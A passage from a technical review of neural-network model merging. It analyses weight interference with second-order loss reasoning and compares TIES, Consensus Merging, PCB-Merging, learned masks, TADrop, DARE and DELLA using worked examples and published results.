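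Deleting B's update at weight 8 would protect A but hurt B. A's loss is lowest when that weight changes by −0.12, and B's when it changes by −0.80. If the curvature is 1 for both, applying the full sum of −0.92 raises A's loss by 0.32 above its minimum and B's by less than 0.01. Deleting B's update leaves a change of −0.12, which keeps A's loss at its minimum but raises B's by 0.23. Averaging the two updates gives −0.46 and raises each loss by about 0.06. The right choice depends on how sharply each specialist's loss curves at that weight, which can't be inferred from the size of the update.

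Small updates can also do harm when they act together. The Hessian has entries for pairs of weights, which matter when several weights feed the same output. With a curvature of 1, a hundred updates of 0.01 add only 0.005 to the loss if they act independently, but 0.5 if they all push one output the same way.

### Where the approximation fails

The second-order formula is accurate only for small changes to the weights. Moayedikia checked it on a classifier with 15 weights, where the exact loss is easy to compute. The quadratic term's median error was 2.9% with a tenth of B's task vector, 22% with the full vector, and 38% with twice the vector. The term overestimated the harm in some cases and underestimated it in others.

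In larger networks, it also matters where the slopes are measured. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, used slopes alone to forecast how A's outputs would change after adding B's vector, for CLIP ViT-B/32 specialists on six image tasks. With a coefficient of 0.2, the forecast from slopes measured at A's specialist closely matched the direction of the real change (cosine similarity 0.95). The forecast from slopes measured at the base model was almost unrelated to it (0.12). All the specialists share this base, but the network's response to B's vector changed direction sharply within the first fifty steps of A's fine-tuning. In pilot tests on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the base forecast was also weaker but still partly matched the real change.

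Even slopes measured at A's specialist gave inaccurate predictions for complete merges. The match fell to between 0.67 and 0.79 across five merging methods, and the accuracy predictions for task arithmetic were off by 11 points on average. Measuring the slopes at two points along the path to the merged model raised the match back above 0.95.

The formula has not yet proved useful for ranking merges of language models. Moayedikia merged pairs of BERT specialists and estimated the quadratic term using squared gradients stored by the optimizer as a proxy for the Hessian. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual rise in loss. The squared distance between the merged model and the specialist, which ignores curvature, did better at 0.39. Either the proxy or the quadratic model was poor, but the experiment doesn't show which.

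Plain distance might work because, if the change isn't aligned with any especially sharp direction, the quadratic term is roughly half the change's squared length times the average curvature. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) relies on this approximation.

### Conflicts at individual weights

The ten-weight example contains several kinds of conflict. The table shows how much each weight raises A's loss above the specialist's, again assuming a curvature of 1 and independent weights.

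| Weight | A's update | B's update | Cost to A, full sum (λ = 1) | Cost to A, average (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| 8 | −0.12 | −0.80 | 0.320 | 0.058 |

At weight 3, the two updates have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which hurts both specialists. Song and Zheng consider sign conflicts perhaps the most damaging kind of interference, and TIES, a widely used merging method, handles them by keeping one direction per weight. Updates with the same sign can also do harm. At weight 2, their full sum overshoots, which hurts A more than the cancellation at weight 3 does. Moayedikia points out that with two specialists and λ = 1, the harm to A depends only on the size of B's update. When λ is below 1, the sign of B's update also matters.

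**Dilution.** Averaging cuts A's update at weight 1 from 0.90 to 0.40, because B's small update counts as much as A's large one. If six more specialists joined with tiny updates that cancelled one another out, the average would be 0.10.

Task vectors can interfere even when only one specialist changes a weight much. B changed weight 5 and A barely changed it, so there is little sign conflict for a sign-based rule to resolve, and B's update still interferes with A. Similarly, both updates to weight 8 are negative, so choosing one direction would leave the largest interference in the table unchanged.

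### Interference without shared weights

Specialists can interfere even when no two of them change the same weight. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, gave each of eight CLIP image specialists its own random eighth of the weights and trained only those. Task arithmetic then reached a normalised accuracy of 76.6%, almost the same as the 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In terms of the formula, A's loss also curves along weights that A's training never moved, so B's updates to those weights can still increase A's loss.

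*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check still interfere when merged, even though their updates are sparse and nearly perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues credit Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023) with identifying weight disentanglement as the condition that task arithmetic needs. It holds when the merged model computes the same function as each specialist on that specialist's own data. Specialists that share weights can still satisfy this condition, and giving each one separate weights doesn't guarantee it.

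Fine-tuning a linearised version of the network, whose outputs depend linearly on its weights, can encourage disentanglement. This improves merging, but on the six image tasks of Hidekel and Raviv it lowered the specialists' accuracy on their own tasks by several points.

### Finding the weights each task needs

The experiment with separate weights did not show whether ordinary merging destroys what the specialists learned or only hides it. Wang and colleagues developed TALL-masks to find out. The method sums the task vectors to get τ_sum, then builds a mask of ones and zeros for each task t. A one keeps the summed change at that weight, and a zero returns the weight to its base value.

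Keeping the summed change leaves the weight |τ_sum − τ_t| away from the specialist's value, and zeroing it leaves the weight |τ_t| away. Choosing the smaller gap at every weight gives the rule

keep the weight if |τ_t| ≥ s · |τ_sum − τ_t|

with s = 1. In practice, Wang and colleagues tune s for each task on validation data, and a smaller s keeps more weights. With two specialists, the right-hand side is just s times the size of the other specialist's update. At s = 0.5 in the ten-weight example, A's mask keeps weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and B's keeps every weight except 1 and 4.

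Applying the masks to the summed vector recovered nearly all of the specialists' accuracy. For CLIP ViT-B/32, normalised accuracy was 99.7% on eight image tasks and 99.2% on twenty, compared with 76.5% and 66.8% for task arithmetic. The larger ViT-L/14 scored between 98.8% and 99.9%. For the language model T5-large, normalised accuracy was 102.2% on a set of seven tasks, 98.7% on a set of eight question-answering tasks, and 96.2% on the eleven tasks in the two sets combined.

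Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the summed vector preserves the task-specific information, because each mask adds one bit per weight from comparing the sum with the original specialist. Still, the mask's choice of weights clearly matters. Masks of the same storage size that kept only the largest 10% of updates reached 82.1% on the twenty image tasks.

Each task has its own mask, so the 99.2% is an average over twenty different networks, stored in 8.2 gigabits instead of 57. As with separate fine-tuned models, choosing the right network requires knowing which task an input belongs to, a requirement that ordinary merging is meant to remove. There is no mask for a question that combines medicine with arithmetic, or for one that resembles none of the training tasks.

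### Selfish and catastrophic weights

The masks can also guide an ordinary merge. Wang and colleagues call a weight "selfish" if only one task's mask includes it, and "catastrophic" if none does. Their method, Consensus Merging, removes both kinds:

1. Build a mask for every task.
2. Count how many masks include each weight.
3. Set the summed update to zero wherever the count is below a threshold k, usually 2.
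4. Multiply what remains by the merging coefficient and add it to the base model.

The result is a single model that needs no task labels at test time, although tuning the masks requires validation data.

In the ten-weight example with s = 0.5, Consensus Merging would keep only the updates at weights 2, 3, 7 and 9. It would delete both extreme updates, at weights 1 and 8, because only one specialist made a large change at each. It would keep an equally large update if both specialists shared it. It would also keep the sign conflicts at weights 3 and 7, because the masks compare the sizes of updates, not their signs.

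A weight can be catastrophic even if every specialist changed it. Suppose eight specialists each raise a weight by 0.1. The sum is 0.8, which is 0.7 more than each specialist's own update, so every mask drops the weight unless s is at most 1/7. The eight updates are identical, but their sum overshoots. Scaling the sum by a smaller coefficient could fix that without deleting the update.

The table shows average accuracy before and after removing both kinds of weight.

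| Model and tasks | Task arithmetic (%) | With Consensus Merging (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 70.8 | 75.0 | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 20 image tasks | 60.6 | 65.4 | 91.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 20 image tasks | 74.0 | 78.9 | 94.7 |
| T5-large, 7 language tasks | 71.9 | 73.5 | 85.9 |
| T5-large, 11 language tasks | 63.6 | 67.5 | 78.7 |

The gains are consistent, but most of the gap to the specialists remains. Some of the deleted selfish weights were useful to the one task that relied on them. TIES, for example, leaves a larger share of selfish weights, and applying Consensus Merging after it worked best on the image tasks when only the catastrophic weights were removed. All these scores are in-distribution, so they don't show whether the deletions help on shifted inputs or held-out tasks.

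### Interference in features

Sun and colleagues instead look for interference in a network's features, the internal signals it computes from each input. They prove that the rise in A's loss is at most a weighted sum of the shifts that B's updates cause in A's features at each layer. They argue that large updates can be major sources of conflict, and that trimming small ones doesn't fix this. Their method removes the parts of B's vector that shift A's features a lot but contribute little to B's own features.

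In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the feature account on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight sentence-understanding tasks and merged all 28 pairs of the resulting models with five methods. For each pair, they computed four measures of weight conflict, including the share of weights with opposite signs and the cosine similarity of the task vectors. They also ran the fine-tuned models on the same small set of examples and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states, the feature vectors a network computes for an input.

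None of the four weight measures correlated significantly with the accuracy lost in merging. Hidden-state distance did for four of the five methods, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. The exception was DARE, which drops updates at random and gave unstable results. Hidden-state distance was clearly the better predictor, but with only 28 pairs built from eight models, the nonsignificant results don't prove that weight conflicts are irrelevant.

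Cao and colleagues support this with a geometric argument. If two specialists' hidden states for an input are a distance Δ apart, no merged state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. This limits any model that has to imitate both specialists on the same inputs. But a merged model usually needs to match each specialist only on that specialist's own inputs, as weight disentanglement requires. Two specialists could differ greatly on medical questions and still merge well, provided the merged model follows the medical specialist on those questions.

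Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested a more specific version of the feature account on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For two task vectors, Zhu computed the part of the merged hidden state that isn't explained by adding their separate effects:

h_merged − h_A − h_B + h_base

The damage in failed merges came from the separate effects of the two task vectors, not from this interaction. In the smaller model, removing the interaction from the hidden states at the last layer left the failed merge's score exactly unchanged. In the larger model, removing it recovered at most 4% of the loss.

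Ranking four merging methods by the distance between the merged model's hidden states and a specialist model's gave the correct order, or close to it, at both model sizes. This distance is therefore a practical check on a merge, and measuring it requires example inputs but no labels.

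## Keeping only the largest updates: trimming and sign election (TIES)

Measuring curvature or hidden states requires example data, which people who download specialist models from a public collection often lack. They do have the weights, so they can see the size and sign of every update. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses only those two properties.

### The four steps

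1. Trim each task vector. Keep the largest k% of its updates by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The default is 20%.
2. Elect a sign for each weight. Add up the trimmed task vectors and take the sign of the total. The direction with more total change wins, even if fewer specialists moved that way.
3. Average the updates that agree. At each weight, take the mean of the surviving updates that have the elected sign. Zeros and opposing updates don't count.
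4. Multiply the result by the merging coefficient λ and add it to the base model.

The table applies these steps to the ten-weight example, keeping 40% of each vector and setting λ = 1.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trimmed | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, trimmed | 0 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
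| Elected sign | + | + | − | + | + | | | − | | |
| TIES | 0.90 | 0.29 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Plain averaging cut A's update at weight 1 to 0.40. TIES leaves it at 0.90 because it excludes B's small update from the average. At weight 3, TIES elects A's sign by a margin of 0.03 and discards B's update.

TIES keeps both extreme updates (the largest tenth of each vector) at full size. It averages each weight only over the vectors that kept it and agree on its direction, so an update that only one specialist kept is never diluted, however many models are merged. But TIES does little to reduce the damage one specialist's extreme update does to another. With a curvature of 1, B's update at weight 8 raises A's loss by 0.23 under TIES, compared with 0.32 under the full sum and 0.06 under the average.

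TIES relies on the assumption that large updates mark the weights that matter most to a specialist's performance. If each specialist's loss is sharp only at the four weights that fine-tuning changed most, and flat elsewhere, TIES raises the combined loss by 0.11 and the plain average raises it by 0.26. If the curvature is instead 1 at every weight for both specialists, no merge does better than the plain average, which raises the combined loss by 0.49, compared with 0.95 for TIES.

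The coefficient λ can make extreme updates even larger. A λ of 1 leaves the mean unchanged, but values above 1 usually performed better on validation data. For a merge of seven specialists fine-tuned from the language model T5-large, the best value was 1.7, which would increase A's update from 0.90 to 1.53.

### Evidence for each step

The evidence that a single specialist can lose most of its updates and stay accurate comes from adapters. Yadav, Tam and colleagues trained eleven (IA)³ adapters for T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights. (IA)³ fine-tuning leaves those weights unchanged and learns a small set of numbers that scale the network's internal signals. Keeping only the largest 20% of an adapter's updates left its accuracy close to the original.

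They also flipped the signs of updates at random. Accuracy fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30%, while flipping the remaining 80% or 70% had little effect. Flipping an update moves a weight twice as far from the specialist's value as zeroing it does, so the lack of much effect is fairly strong evidence that the small updates are dispensable. But an adapter has far fewer numbers than a full task vector, and the tests covered only the tasks the adapters were trained on.

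Removing one step of TIES at a time gives a less flattering picture of trimming. The scores are validation averages.

| Version | T5-base, fully fine-tuned | (IA)³ adapters on T0-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Zeros count in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Coefficient fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Trimming added 1.5 points on T5-base and almost nothing on the adapters. The last two changes hurt performance more, and both shrink the merged update, so the size of the remaining updates seems to matter at least as much as which ones are kept. Later experiments tested trimming and sign election separately, and in some comparisons trimming by size did worse than dropping updates at random.

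Sign election leaves a lot of room for improvement. When Yadav, Tam and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those of an adapter trained jointly on all eleven tasks, the merge's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint adapter's own 73.1. This isn't practical, since anyone with the joint adapter could just use it. Signs from a joint adapter trained on 32 examples per task improved on the elected signs by only 1.3 points.

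Some of the sign conflicts that the election resolves may be noise. Ten BERT checkpoints fine-tuned on the same task had conflicting signs roughly as often as checkpoints fine-tuned on different tasks. With little trimming, the same-task checkpoints conflicted at almost 80% of weights. Ten checkpoints with random signs would conflict at 99.8% of weights, so a high conflict rate needn't mean that the tasks require opposing updates.

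On the specialists' own tasks, TIES with a tuned coefficient beat task arithmetic by 3.6 points on T5-large (76.9 against 73.3), by 3.5 on the CLIP image model ViT-B/32, and by 0.7 on T5-base. With default settings, TIES still beat task arithmetic on T5-large and CLIP, but lost to it by about four points on T5-base.

### The test on held-out language tasks

Yadav, Tam and colleagues also tested their T5 merges out of distribution, on six held-out tasks. Three involved answering questions, one involved deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and two involved choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The seven specialists had trained on other question-answering and sentence-completion datasets, and on paraphrase and coreference tasks. In the table, RegMean is an older method that fits each merged layer to the specialists' outputs. The last row shows the score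 expected from guessing, calculated from the number of answer options in each task.

| Model | T5-base (%) | T5-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.1 | 27.6 |
| Average specialist | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Best specialist | 37.4 | 33.4 |
| Plain average | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| RegMean | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| TIES | 35.3 | 40.4 |
| Random guessing | 34.7 | 34.7 |

TIES was the best merging method on both T5-base and T5-large. On T5-large, it also beat the best single-task model by seven points. On T5-base, two single-task models scored higher than TIES, one trained on a small set of science questions (37.4) and the other on paraphrases (35.9).

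Both base models score below chance, so they had little ability on these tasks for fine-tuning to damage or merging to preserve. On T5-base, TIES is barely above chance. T5-large started at 28.1% on the word-meaning task, a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%. TIES raised that to 59.4%, which accounts for 5.2 of its 12.8 points of improvement over the base model.

The test sets also look very small. On five of the six tasks, nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 examples per task. In that case, the standard error of each average is about three points, and the one-point lead over RegMean on T5-base amounts to two examples. The T5-large result is still encouraging, but it dates from 2023 and the model has under a billion weights. It shows a weak model getting somewhat better at unfamiliar tasks, but not that TIES protects abilities the base model already had.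 CLIP is better suited to testing that because it starts well above chance, and Zhang and colleagues tested TIES on their thirteen held-out image datasets.

### Scoring updates within and across tasks

TIES ranks each update only against others in the same task vector, and then gives all the survivors an equal say. Du, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging*, proposed PCB-Merging, which scores every update in two ways. For specialist i out of K,

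within_i = softmax( K · Norm(τ_i ⊙ τ_i) )

across_i = Σ_j softmax( Norm(τ_i ⊙ τ_j) )

score_i = within_i ⊙ across_i

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Norm normalises the products. Softmax turns the normalised products into positive shares that sum to 1 and gives larger products disproportionately larger shares. The first score grows with an update's size. The second also grows when other specialists moved the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they moved it in the opposite direction. In the ten-weight example, the product of the two specialists' updates is 0.084 at weight 2, where they agree, and −0.055 at weight 3, where they conflict.

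The method keeps the highest-scoring 20% of each task vector by default, or 10% for large language models. It averages the kept updates, weighted by their scores, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. It has no sign election, so opposing updates that are both kept partly cancel.

PCB-Merging is even more biased toward extreme updates than TIES. A's update at weight 1 is three times the size of its update at weight 2, and squaring raises that ratio to nine. When only one specialist keeps a weight, the weighted mean equals that specialist's full update, whatever its score.

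In PCB-Merging, dropping low-scoring updates raised T5-base's score on the specialists' own tasks by 4.9 points, more than any other component did and much more than trimming did in TIES. PCB-Merging beat TIES on those tasks by 1.8 points on both T5 models. It beat TIES by 0.9 points when merging three Llama-2 7B specialists, for Chinese, mathematics and code.

Du and colleagues repeated the test on six held-out tasks and reported 37.2% for T5-base and 42.5% for T5-large. Both scores are about two points above TIES, but the baseline scores match the earlier ones to the decimal, so the same doubts about chance and sample size apply. The T5-base merge still scored slightly below the best single specialist.

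A second experiment is a better test of shifted inputs. Du and colleagues merged five emotion classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa-base, a text encoder, on different sources such as dialogues, tweets and tales. They tested the merged model on five new sources of 1,250 to 7,102 texts each, and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds.

| Method | Specialists' own sources (%) | New sources (%) |
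|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own source | 51.4 | not reported |
| Plain average | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| RegMean | 34.2 | 21.3 |
| TIES | 34.5 | 21.5 |
| PCB-Merging | 35.6 | 22.2 |

Both sparsifying methods were far better than the plain average on new text, but hardly better than RegMean, which doesn't sparsify. Every merge also lost at least 15 points on the specialists' own sources. Without the specialists' scores on the new sources, we can't tell whether merging beat keeping a single specialist.

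Du and colleagues list among their limitations that the size of an update may not always represent its importance.

### Learning which updates matter

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, tested size against a direct measure of usefulness. For each specialist they learned a mask that decides which updates to keep. The mask starts as a vector S of ordinary numbers, and training minimises

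loss( θ_base + σ(S) ⊙ τ ) + α · Σ σ(S)

The function σ maps each entry of S to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards good performance by the partly restored specialist on its own task, and the second adds a penalty of α for each update kept. Rounding then turns each entry into 0 or 1. The updates never change. He et al. used 64 labelled examples per task and chose masks that keep about 1% of the weights.

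To merge, they add the selected updates to the base model and average them wherever masks overlap. There is no merging coefficient to tune.

With 1% of their updates, RoBERTa specialists averaged 80.4% on twelve language tasks, compared with 81.1% with all updates. CLIP specialists scored 89.5% on eight image tasks, compared with 90.5%. GPT2-XL, a larger text generator, kept about 95% of its specialists' performance, even though He and colleagues had to use substitute datasets to learn the masks that select which updates to keep. When they selected updates by size instead of learning masks, the best merges needed 5 to 10% of the weights.

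So an update's size is a usable but inefficient guide to its importance, at least on the specialist's own task. Part of the mask's advantage may come from learning the task again, because setting its 125 million entries with labelled examples is a kind of training. The merged models kept improving as the masks were trained on more examples, which fits that explanation.

The masks rarely selected weights in the early layers. He et al. also report that the selected regions concentrate in LayerNorm, the components that rescale a layer's signals. LayerNorm holds only about 0.03% of RoBERTa-base's weights, too few to make up most of a 1% region, so the finding must mean that the masks select an unusually high share of the LayerNorm weights.

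The next table compares merges by average accuracy. TIES and task arithmetic use default settings here.

| Method | Kept per specialist | RoBERTa-base, 12 language tasks (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, overlaps averaged | 1% | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Largest updates, overlaps averaged | 5% | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 5% | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| TIES | 20% | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 62.6 | 69.2 |

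The methods in the second and third rows both start by keeping the largest 5% of updates, but their scores on the language tasks differ by 22 points. He et al. attribute this gap to sign election. When only two specialists change the same weight in opposite directions, sign election discards one of the two updates completely, which can remove updates that a task needs.

That may not explain the whole gap. In the ten-weight example, averaging the overlaps differs from TIES only at weight 3, where it gives −0.015 instead of −0.25. The coefficient is another possible cause. He et al. give 0.4 as the default for both task arithmetic and TIES, while the TIES recipe uses 1. Their tuned version of TIES reached 62.1% on the language tasks, but they only searched coefficients up to 1, below the values that had worked best on T5-large.

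Learned masks may help preserve general abilities, because most weights stay at their base values. The merge of eight CLIP specialists changed only about 7% of the weights and kept more of the base model's ImageNet accuracy than the other merges in the comparison. He and colleagues didn't test shifted inputs. Training a mask on in-distribution examples doesn't favor keeping updates that matter only on other data.

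Song and Zheng describe variants of trimming that fall between ranking updates by size and learning a full mask. These variants rank updates by gradients accumulated during fine-tuning or by Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Both measures approximate the curvature that determines interference better than size does, but public checkpoints rarely include the gradients.

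### Different keep rates for different parts of the network

TIES applies one keep rate everywhere, although updates are spread differently in different parts of a network. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, proposed TADrop, which sets a rate for each tensor, a single block of weights such as one layer's matrix. The rate is

r = median of |updates| / 95th percentile of |updates|

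TADrop keeps a fraction r of a tensor's updates, choosing the largest, and then scales them up until the tensor's length (the square root of its summed squares) is the same as before. r is small if a few updates are much larger than the rest, and larger if the sizes are more even. Updates that follow a bell curve around zero give r = 0.34.

If each vector in the ten-weight example is one tensor, r is about 0.21 for A and about 0.20 for B, so the method keeps two updates from each. Scaling then enlarges the extreme update in A from 0.90 to 0.97 and the one in B from −0.80 to −0.88.

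Replacing the trimming step in TIES with TADrop raised ViT-B/32 accuracy on eight CLIP image tasks from 72.7% to 73.6% without using any data. A version that adjusts the drop rates on 32 validation examples per task reached 74.5%, and it beat TIES by 5.6 points on RoBERTa language specialists. An earlier version without this adjustment gained only 0.1 points over TIES on GPT-2 specialists.

The scaling seems to matter more than the separate rates. Luo and colleagues tested the parts of TADrop on CLIP with EMR-Merging, which stores an extra mask for each task and so requires the task's identity at test time. The unsparsified merge scored 88.7%. One global keep rate raised this to 89.9% and separate rates raised it to 90.7%, but separate rates without the scaling lowered it to 86.8%.

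Other methods set a separate pruning rate for each layer. MALS, which appears in an appendix to *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), removes half of all updates. It divides the cuts among layers according to how much the task vectors conflict in each layer and how large their updates are on average. Chopra, Rambhia and Adve (2025), in *LEWIS (LayEr WIse Sparsity)*, ran the model on calibration examples and used its internal signals to decide which layers to prune less. This improved merged language models by up to 4% on code and 11.3% on mathematics compared with uniform rates.

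None of these gains is evidence of robustness to distribution shift. Luo and colleagues scored their merges on the specialists' own kinds of task, and LEWIS by design favours benchmarks that resemble its calibration data. A layer that looks unimportant on mathematics problems may matter for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered held-out data when they designed their layer-wise method, which removes a specialist's changes to whole layers.

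## Dropping updates at random and rescaling the rest (DARE)

Trimming treats an update's size as a sign of its importance. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", ignores size altogether. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced it with two steps:

1. Set each update to zero with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Divide every surviving update by 1 − p.

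Neither dropping nor rescaling needs data. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, DARE keeps about one update in ten and multiplies each remaining update by ten. The result is a sparse task vector that any merging method can use.

### The mean and the variance

DARE turns an update u into u/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and into 0 otherwise. So

mean = (1 − p) · u/(1 − p) + p · 0 = u

variance = (1 − p) · u²/(1 − p)² − u² = u² · p/(1 − p)

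The expected square of each rescaled update is u²/(1 − p), so the expected squared length of the task vector grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that factor is ten and the variance of each rescaled update is 9u².

In the ten-weight example, A's extreme update (the largest tenth of its vector) is 0.90. At p = 0.9, DARE changes it to 9.0 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.90, but no single draw is close to that. This update accounts for 78% of the vector's squared length, so it also accounts for 78% of the variance that DARE adds.

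Yu and colleagues proved only that DARE preserves the average output of a linear layer. But a user drops the updates once and keeps the result, so the variance matters too. It does little harm when many small updates contribute to the same output. Suppose that 100 updates of 0.01 together raise an output by 1. After DARE at p = 0.9, the change still averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a single update of 1 makes the whole change, the standard deviation is 3. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in that output, its expected rise is 0.045 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Deleting the change would raise the loss by 0.5 in either case, so DARE does much less harm than deletion when the change is spread over many small updates, and much more when it comes from one large update.

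Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, supplied the missing bound. If x_j is the input that update u_j multiplies, the change in a layer's output has standard deviation

√( p/(1 − p) · Σ (u_j x_j)² )

Under their bound, when p is above one half, the change stays within √(2 ln(2/γ)) standard deviations with probability at least 1 − γ, or about 2.7 standard deviations for 95% confidence. A large update adds little noise if its input is usually close to zero, but shifted data may move that input away from zero.

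Deng and colleagues also proposed dividing the surviving updates by some q larger than 1 − p, which reduces the variance but no longer preserves the mean exactly. In the example with 100 small updates, the q that minimises the expected squared error at p = 0.9 is 0.109, close to DARE's 0.1. For the single large update, it is 1, which means no rescaling. In practice, they choose q by testing several values on labelled data, or by comparing the model's last-layer outputs before and after dropping.

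At p = 0.99, ordinary DARE lowered the score of MetaMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, from 65.5% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tuning q raised the score to 34.9%. On a sentiment task, the text encoder BERT scored 90.3% before dropping, 51.0% after ordinary DARE and 85.6% with a tuned q. Fine-tuning BERT with a penalty on the squared size of its updates raised its score after ordinary DARE to 88.2%.

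### The update sizes at which DARE breaks down

Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a language model's parameters by no more than about 0.002, and that DARE could often remove 90% of these changes without much loss in performance. Larger models tolerated higher drop rates. With 99% of the changes removed, the mathematics specialist WizardMath still worked at 70 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 13 billion. Exceptions included the 70-billion-parameter instruction specialist WizardLM, whose score on an instruction-following test fell sharply with 90% removed.

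Rescaling is essential at these drop rates. With 90% of WizardMath-7B's updates dropped, its internal features had a cosine similarity with the originals above 0.95 if the remaining updates were rescaled, and about 0.68 if they weren't.

DARE failed most clearly on WizardCoder-Python-13B, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama, itself a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. Most of WizardCoder's updates are within 0.0002 of zero when measured from Code Llama, but a fifth exceed 0.038 in absolute size when measured from Llama 2. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and dropped only 10% of the updates, the model's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 63.4% to 0.

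The variance formula makes this less surprising, because dropping 10% of the entries in a task vector with large updates can add more noise than dropping 90% in one with small updates. At p = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of a third of the update, or about 0.013 for an update of 0.038. For an update of 0.002, the standard deviation is only 0.006 even at p = 0.9.

Deng and colleagues saw the same result with another model fine-tuned for mathematics, whose updates averaged 0.017 in size. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5% to 0 when 30% of its updates were dropped at random and the rest rescaled, but only to 61.0% when the smallest 30% were removed. In both failures the updates were large throughout, so neither isolates the effect of a few extreme updates among otherwise small ones. That part of the argument rests on the formula.

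### What DARE does in a merge

Yu and colleagues suggested that DARE would also reduce interference, since fewer updates remain to conflict. At p = 0.9, two fine-tuned models both keep their update to a given weight only 1% of the time. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version for a family of language models in which random dropping replaces the trimming step of TIES, and sign election then resolves the few remaining conflicts.

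But at p = 0.9 the surviving updates are ten times larger, so fewer collisions needn't mean less interference. In the second-order formula for interference, DARE leaves the harm from B's mean update unchanged and adds a variance term. If A's loss has a curvature of 1 at every weight, the expected rise in that loss from adding B's whole vector grows from 0.46 to 4.6. Each extra specialist adds more noise. Consistent with this, *DPPA* (2024), which proposes a different pruning rule, reports that DARE's scores fell sharply when a third domain was added to a two-domain merge.

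The measured gains from DARE in merges are mostly small. Yu and colleagues merged Llama 2 13B specialists in instruction following, mathematics and code. They report a 3.2% relative gain over the mathematics specialist on GSM8K for the instruction and mathematics merge. That merge scored 66.3% both with and without DARE, so the gain came from merging. They also report a 19.6% relative gain over the code specialist on MBPP, a coding test. On MBPP, the merge scored 33.0% with DARE and 32.4% without it, and the instruction specialist alone scored 34.0%.

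DARE helped TIES more, raising the GSM8K score of the merged instruction and mathematics models from 15.8% to 36.2%, though task arithmetic still scored far higher. On small text encoders, DARE's average effect ranged from a loss of 0.03 points to a gain of 0.84 across five merging methods.

### Making large updates more likely to survive (DELLA)

Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, kept the random draw but tied the odds to size. Within each row of a weight matrix, DELLA ranks the n updates from largest (r = 0) to smallest (r = n − 1) and drops each with probability

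p_r = p − ε/2 + (ε/n) · r

where ε sets how far the probabilities spread around p. It divides each survivor by its own 1 − p_r, which keeps every mean unchanged. Sign election and averaging follow, as in TIES. Equal probabilities would turn the first step into DARE, and probabilities of only 0 and 1 would turn it into trimming.

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.4, DELLA drops A's ten updates with an average probability of 0.68, and their variances sum to 1.15. For DARE with the same drop rate, the sum is 2.21, so DELLA roughly halves the noise. It doesn't remove the problem, because it still drops A's largest update, 0.90, half the time and otherwise doubles it to 1.80.

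Deep and colleagues merged models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics and code, then tested the merged models on one benchmark per skill. On average, DELLA beat DARE by 1.2 points, TIES by 3.6 and task arithmetic by 11.1. When they compared only the dropping rules, DELLA's scored higher on five of nine individual scores and two of four averages. Basing the probability of dropping an update on its size seems to be a modest improvement over using the same probability for every update.

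### Random dropping compared with trimming

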